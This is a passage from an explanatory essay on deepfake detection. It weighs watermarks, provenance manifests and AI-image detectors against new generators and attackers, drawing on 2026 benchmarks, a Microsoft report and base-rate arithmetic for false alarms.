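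The best protection is to leave identity out of the manifest. Young and colleagues treat privacy as a critical part of provenance law, and see value in identity when a person or organization includes it deliberately. Apple's design shows that a picture can be verified without naming the photographer. Gregory reports that every Reference Image has the same Apple signature and that verification doesn't rely on location. But a record without a name can still expose someone if it contains an exact time and place, or an identifier that recurs across several pictures. A person at risk needs to be able to turn off the watermark and the online copy as well as the metadata.

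### Generators that add no marks

Watermarks sometimes expose fakes. *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (eWeek, July 2026) described a widely shared AI-generated image of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. Fact-checkers at Snopes found Google's watermark in it because whoever made the image had used a tool that adds the mark and hadn't removed it.

The website that Google launched in October 2026 for checking images and videos recognizes only those made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, according to Novak. If it finds nothing, the image or video may still come from another AI generator. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. For their own experiment, Nemecek and colleagues switched off the watermark built into Stable Diffusion XL. Anyone who runs an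 open model on their own computer may be able to do the same.

California's rule for hosting sites may make unmarked generators harder to find, but it can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no disclosures, and would rely mainly on detectors to catch it. A provenance validator finds nothing in such a fake, just as it finds nothing in an old family photograph or a copy of the flooded bridge image that has lost all its marks.

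## Can deepfake detectors keep pace with generators?

When a fake carries no marks, a detector is often the only automatic check left. Tests from 2026 suggest that detectors can catch up with new generators after retraining, but that they fall behind again when the next generators appear. Even a good detector makes too many errors to settle a dispute by itself.

### What Jenks has said

Jenks has talked more about how quickly generators are improving than about how accurate detectors are. ITU's *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI* (2024) reports that at a workshop in May 2024 he showed AI-generated pictures from six months earlier and a mosaic of newer ones to illustrate how fast the technology was advancing. He described C2PA's standard as an example of "affirmative authenticity", a cryptographically secure way of marking content. The report attributes no opinion about detectors to him.

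Jenks made his "passe" remark that December, on the podcast that Avid summarized, while explaining which question C2PA was trying to answer. He wanted to know which parts of an image AI had altered, but also "In what way, at what point in the workflow?", and he said the media industry still lacked the vocabulary to describe such edits. A signed manifest can list edits, such as brightening the sky, in the order they were made, which a detector can't do if it returns only one score for the whole picture.

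The use of AI in ordinary phones strengthens his point. Young and colleagues expect phone and editing software to leave some AI alteration in most media, which will make it hard to separate cosmetic changes from ones that affect the meaning. They add that detectors have more trouble when AI has filled in or extended only part of a picture. But for anonymous fakes, it still matters whether AI made the picture. When fact-checkers looked into the picture of Senator McConnell in a hospital bed, that was the main thing people needed to know.

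Neither remark is a verdict on detectors, and Jenks does not appear to have given one publicly on his own. In the 2025 interview with Smith, he mentioned "classifiers" only in passing. But the 2026 Microsoft report, which he wrote with eleven others, makes a detailed case against relying on detectors. At least two of his co-authors, Thomas Roca and Juan Lavista Ferres, have also published research on detectors, so this is not just the view of people promoting a rival technique.

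### The argument against relying on detectors

Young and colleagues describe a continual "cat-and-mouse" race between generators and detectors. Their argument has four steps, though they leave the first mostly implicit:

1. A detector learns to recognize traces of the generators in its training data.
2. Developers keep releasing new generators, and attackers learn to fool the detectors.
3. Detectors will therefore always make some errors.
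4. The better a detector performs, the more people trust it, and the more harm its remaining errors do.

Researchers build a typical detector by training a neural network to tell real images from AI-generated ones. The network gives each new image a score, and the detector labels the image "fake" if its score is above a chosen threshold. Other detectors look for particular faults, such as inconsistent noise, odd lighting or unnatural blinking. One method described at the ITU workshop checks faces in video for the slight color changes that a pulse produces.

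A cue like that is useful only until generators can reproduce it. Advice to the public has the same weakness. In *Fighting deepfakes with more transparency about AI*, an October 2024 Microsoft feature that also quoted Jenks, Ho told readers to look for misspellings, blurry figures and mismatched clothing.

The first step is too strong if it means that detectors recognize only images from generators they were trained on. ITU notes that a network trained on images from a single GAN, an older type of image generator, could recognize images from various other GANs. Related generators can evidently leave similar traces. Researchers can measure how far this carries over to the newest systems.

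### How well do detectors handle new generators?

Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors could reach about 95% accuracy (the share of all images labeled correctly) if the generators were known and nobody had tried to fool the detector. They also cite research that found off-the-shelf detectors had precision below 70% on difficult benchmarks with leading AI tools. Precision is the share of flagged images that are fake, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

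The 95% estimate is plausible for familiar generators. *GenShield* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 94.9% on a 2023 benchmark, but the benchmark's fakes came from systems such as StyleGAN and DALL-E 2, which are now several generations old.

Newer fakes are much harder to detect. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 126,600 fakes from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026, with an equal number of real images. They first tested 15 published detectors as released. Most scored close to 50%, about the same as guessing. Three caught at most 0.2% of the fakes because they labelled nearly every image real. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped, because the detectors' scores barely separated the fakes from the real images.

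The researchers then retrained the detectors on 5% of the collection. One of them, AIDE, had caught 0.1% of the fakes and now caught 88.2%, although it also began flagging more real images. The training set contained only about 240 fakes per generator, so catching up took surprisingly little data. The best result came from the researchers' own detector, MAFDNet, which they also tested on two outside collections:

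| Test images | Overall accuracy | Fakes caught | Real images cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGI-26, same generators as in training | 88.5% | 87.3% | 89.7% |
| DailyBench | 69.8% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| Treasure-37 | 68.3% | 84.0% | 52.6% |

The detector's accuracy ranged from 66% to 82% on the individual generators that Ding and colleagues list as absent from the training data. New generators don't explain the whole drop. On Treasure-37, the detector caught 84% of the fakes but wrongly flagged almost half of the real images. A detector can apparently overfit to the real photographs in its training data as well as to the fakes.

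Another 2026 test gives more reason for optimism. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tests a detector called FOX on 14 generators released after December 2024, including GPT-Image-2 and Veo 3. Its average AUC was 93.4 out of 100, compared with 88.8 for the next best method. An AUC of 93.4 means that FOX gives a randomly chosen fake image a higher score than a randomly chosen real one about 93% of the time. On all 33 generators in the test, it scored 96.1, less than three points higher than on the newer ones.

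AUC measures how well a detector ranks images, not how accurately it classifies them, so a detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms at any useful threshold. The release dates rule out overlap with Chameleon, the image collection used to choose the final version of each detector, but not necessarily with the training images. Still, a score this high is hard to reconcile with the idea that detectors are useless against anything new.

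More training data alone may not close the remaining gap. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Detectors Fail* that detectors trained on large datasets still get worse when the generation settings change. The team searched a generator for variations that ordinary sampling rarely produces, then trained the detector on the ones it got wrong. This improved results on unseen generators across several benchmarks.

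Companies will probably rely on the simpler method of collecting images from each new generator as it appears. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, describe a contest with fakes from 42 generators. The organizers left most of the strongest generators out of the training images they supplied, but one team made its own training images with Qwen-Image, one of the excluded models, and another collected images from commercial generators. The contest is therefore a weaker test of detection on unseen generators, but it realistically shows how a well-funded detection team works.

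That method requires access to the generator. A team can pay for images from a commercial service on the day it launches, but it can't collect any from a private model it doesn't know exists. All these results also concern only images. Young and colleagues call fake audio a difficult problem because languages, accents, recording quality and compression vary so much.

### What happens when someone attacks the detector?

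An attacker can keep altering a fake until it gets past a deepfake detector, just as with a public watermark detector. Young and colleagues cite research in which sophisticated attacks often cut the share of deepfakes caught to below 70%, and sometimes below 30%, when detectors were set to raise few false alarms.

Developers can make a detector harder to fool through adversarial training, in which they attack it themselves, add the images that fooled it to the training data with the correct labels, and retrain it. In Microsoft's experiments, this cut the success rate of black-box attacks, where the attacker sees the detector's answers but not its inner workings, from 41% to 2%. This is strong evidence that attackers don't always win. But Young and colleagues claim only that this kind of protection will help against "less sophisticated attacks", and a detector trained on one kind of attack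 may still fail against another.

They also recommend restricting access to detectors. Trusted partners would get a limited number of queries and see only a label, because an attacker could use a confidence score to check whether each small change helps a fake evade detection.

None of this prevents a reversal attack in which the detector is correct. Someone could feed the flooded-bridge photograph into an AI system, ask for a similar picture and submit that copy to a detector. The detector would correctly label the copy synthetic, and the mayor could cite that result to dismiss the original. Young and colleagues say that only a digital signature on the original can be trusted to protect against such claims.

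### What a 95% accurate detector gets wrong

Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and correctly clears 95% of real images. How far to trust its answer depends on how common fakes are among the pictures it checks. Here are its results on 10,000 images in two situations:

| | 1% are fake | 90% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 95 | 8,550 |
| Fakes cleared | 5 | 450 |
| Real images flagged | 495 | 50 |
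| Real images cleared | 9,405 | 950 |
| Share of flagged images that are fake | 16% | 99% |
| Share of cleared images that are fake | 0.05% | 32% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. If 1% of the images are fake, as might be true of ordinary uploads to a photo site, five out of six flagged images are real, so a site that labeled every flagged image "AI-generated" would mostly be wrongly accusing honest photographers. If 90% are fake, as in a folder of pictures that fact-checkers already suspect, a flag is very reliable, but almost a third of the cleared images are fake.

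The detector flags 95% of fakes and 5% of real images, so a flag multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 19. Odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, or a 16% chance. The flag is strong evidence, but fakes were so rare to begin with that the picture is still probably real. With MAFDNet's error rates on familiar generators, only about 8% of flagged images would be fake in the first situation.

Young and colleagues worry most about fakes that a trusted detector clears. They call it a paradox that the best detectors may make the most damaging mistakes, because people will trust them most. This is convincing for any single mistake, but a better detector doesn't necessarily do more harm overall. If an improvement cut the share of missed fakes from 30% to 5%, each remaining miss would have to do more than six times as much damage for the total to rise. The report gives no measurements of that damage.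 Its warning is a good reason to tell people about a detector's error rates, but not to avoid improving the detector.

### The case for using detectors anyway

At the 2023 event where Jenks spoke, Matthew Turek of DARPA asked what kind of adversary a defense could stop. According to the CSIS transcript, he accepted that people with enough skill and resources can often overcome sophisticated defenses, but he still thought it worthwhile to take lone individuals and poorly funded groups "off the table".

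DARPA's programs looked for digital, physical and semantic evidence, sometimes with tens of detectors, and Turek said a forger would have to fool all of them. But if a single alarm is enough to label a picture fake, using more detectors also means flagging more real pictures. Ten detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of real images, and make their mistakes independently, would together flag 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of real photographs.

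Requiring agreement has the opposite effect. When 1% of images are fake, the share of flagged images that are fake rises from 16% to about 78% if two independent detectors must both flag an image, but a forger has to fool only one of them. Detectors trained on similar images will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Turek's mixture of evidence helps, because a detector that analyzes noise and one that analyzes shadows are less likely to fail on the same picture. A person who can weigh the detectors' results will probably do better than either fixed rule.

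Turek also described a tool that protects senior leaders from deepfakes and is trained on a large amount of data about each person. The tool presumably depends less on traces left by particular generators, because it can learn how the real person looks, speaks and moves. He wanted to make it cheap and quick enough to protect the people who document wars and abuses.

WITNESS works on detection for people in that position. In remarks published by the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, its director, Sam Gregory, said WITNESS was already calling for investment in detection in 2018. In 2025 the group announced a global benchmark for detectors, which Young and colleagues cite when they call for better testing in real-world conditions.

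At the ITU workshop, Gregory warned that journalists and governments would find deepfakes harder to identify without easy access to detection tools. He said there were not yet many deepfakes, but analyzing each suspicious item and explaining the result to the public already took a lot of time. A large increase could overwhelm the people doing this work.

His call for easy access conflicts with the Microsoft report's advice to keep detectors restricted. A large broadcaster might well qualify as a trusted partner, but a freelance reporter in a war zone may not, even though the freelancer is more likely to receive footage with no credentials from a stranger. Hiding the confidence score also prevents honest investigators from seeing whether a result was nearly certain or just over the threshold. As a compromise, organizations like WITNESS could have access to the scores and run checks for reporters.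 That would keep the tool away from most attackers, but it would add to the workload Gregory described.

Young and colleagues value detectors more than the phrase "complementary role" in their Microsoft report suggests. They say detectors are and will remain important for forensic experts who know how the tools fail, but they rule out using a detector's answer as high-confidence proof. The 2026 results support their claim that detection can't stand alone, but give little support to a claim that it fails altogether.

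The word "complementary" is also misleading for fakes made with open-source or custom-built models, which usually have no manifest or watermark for a detector to complement. The report calls detectors the "main line of defense" against these fakes. An editor who receives such a picture of the flooded bridge can run a detector, but then has to look for other photographs of the flood or call someone who lives nearby.
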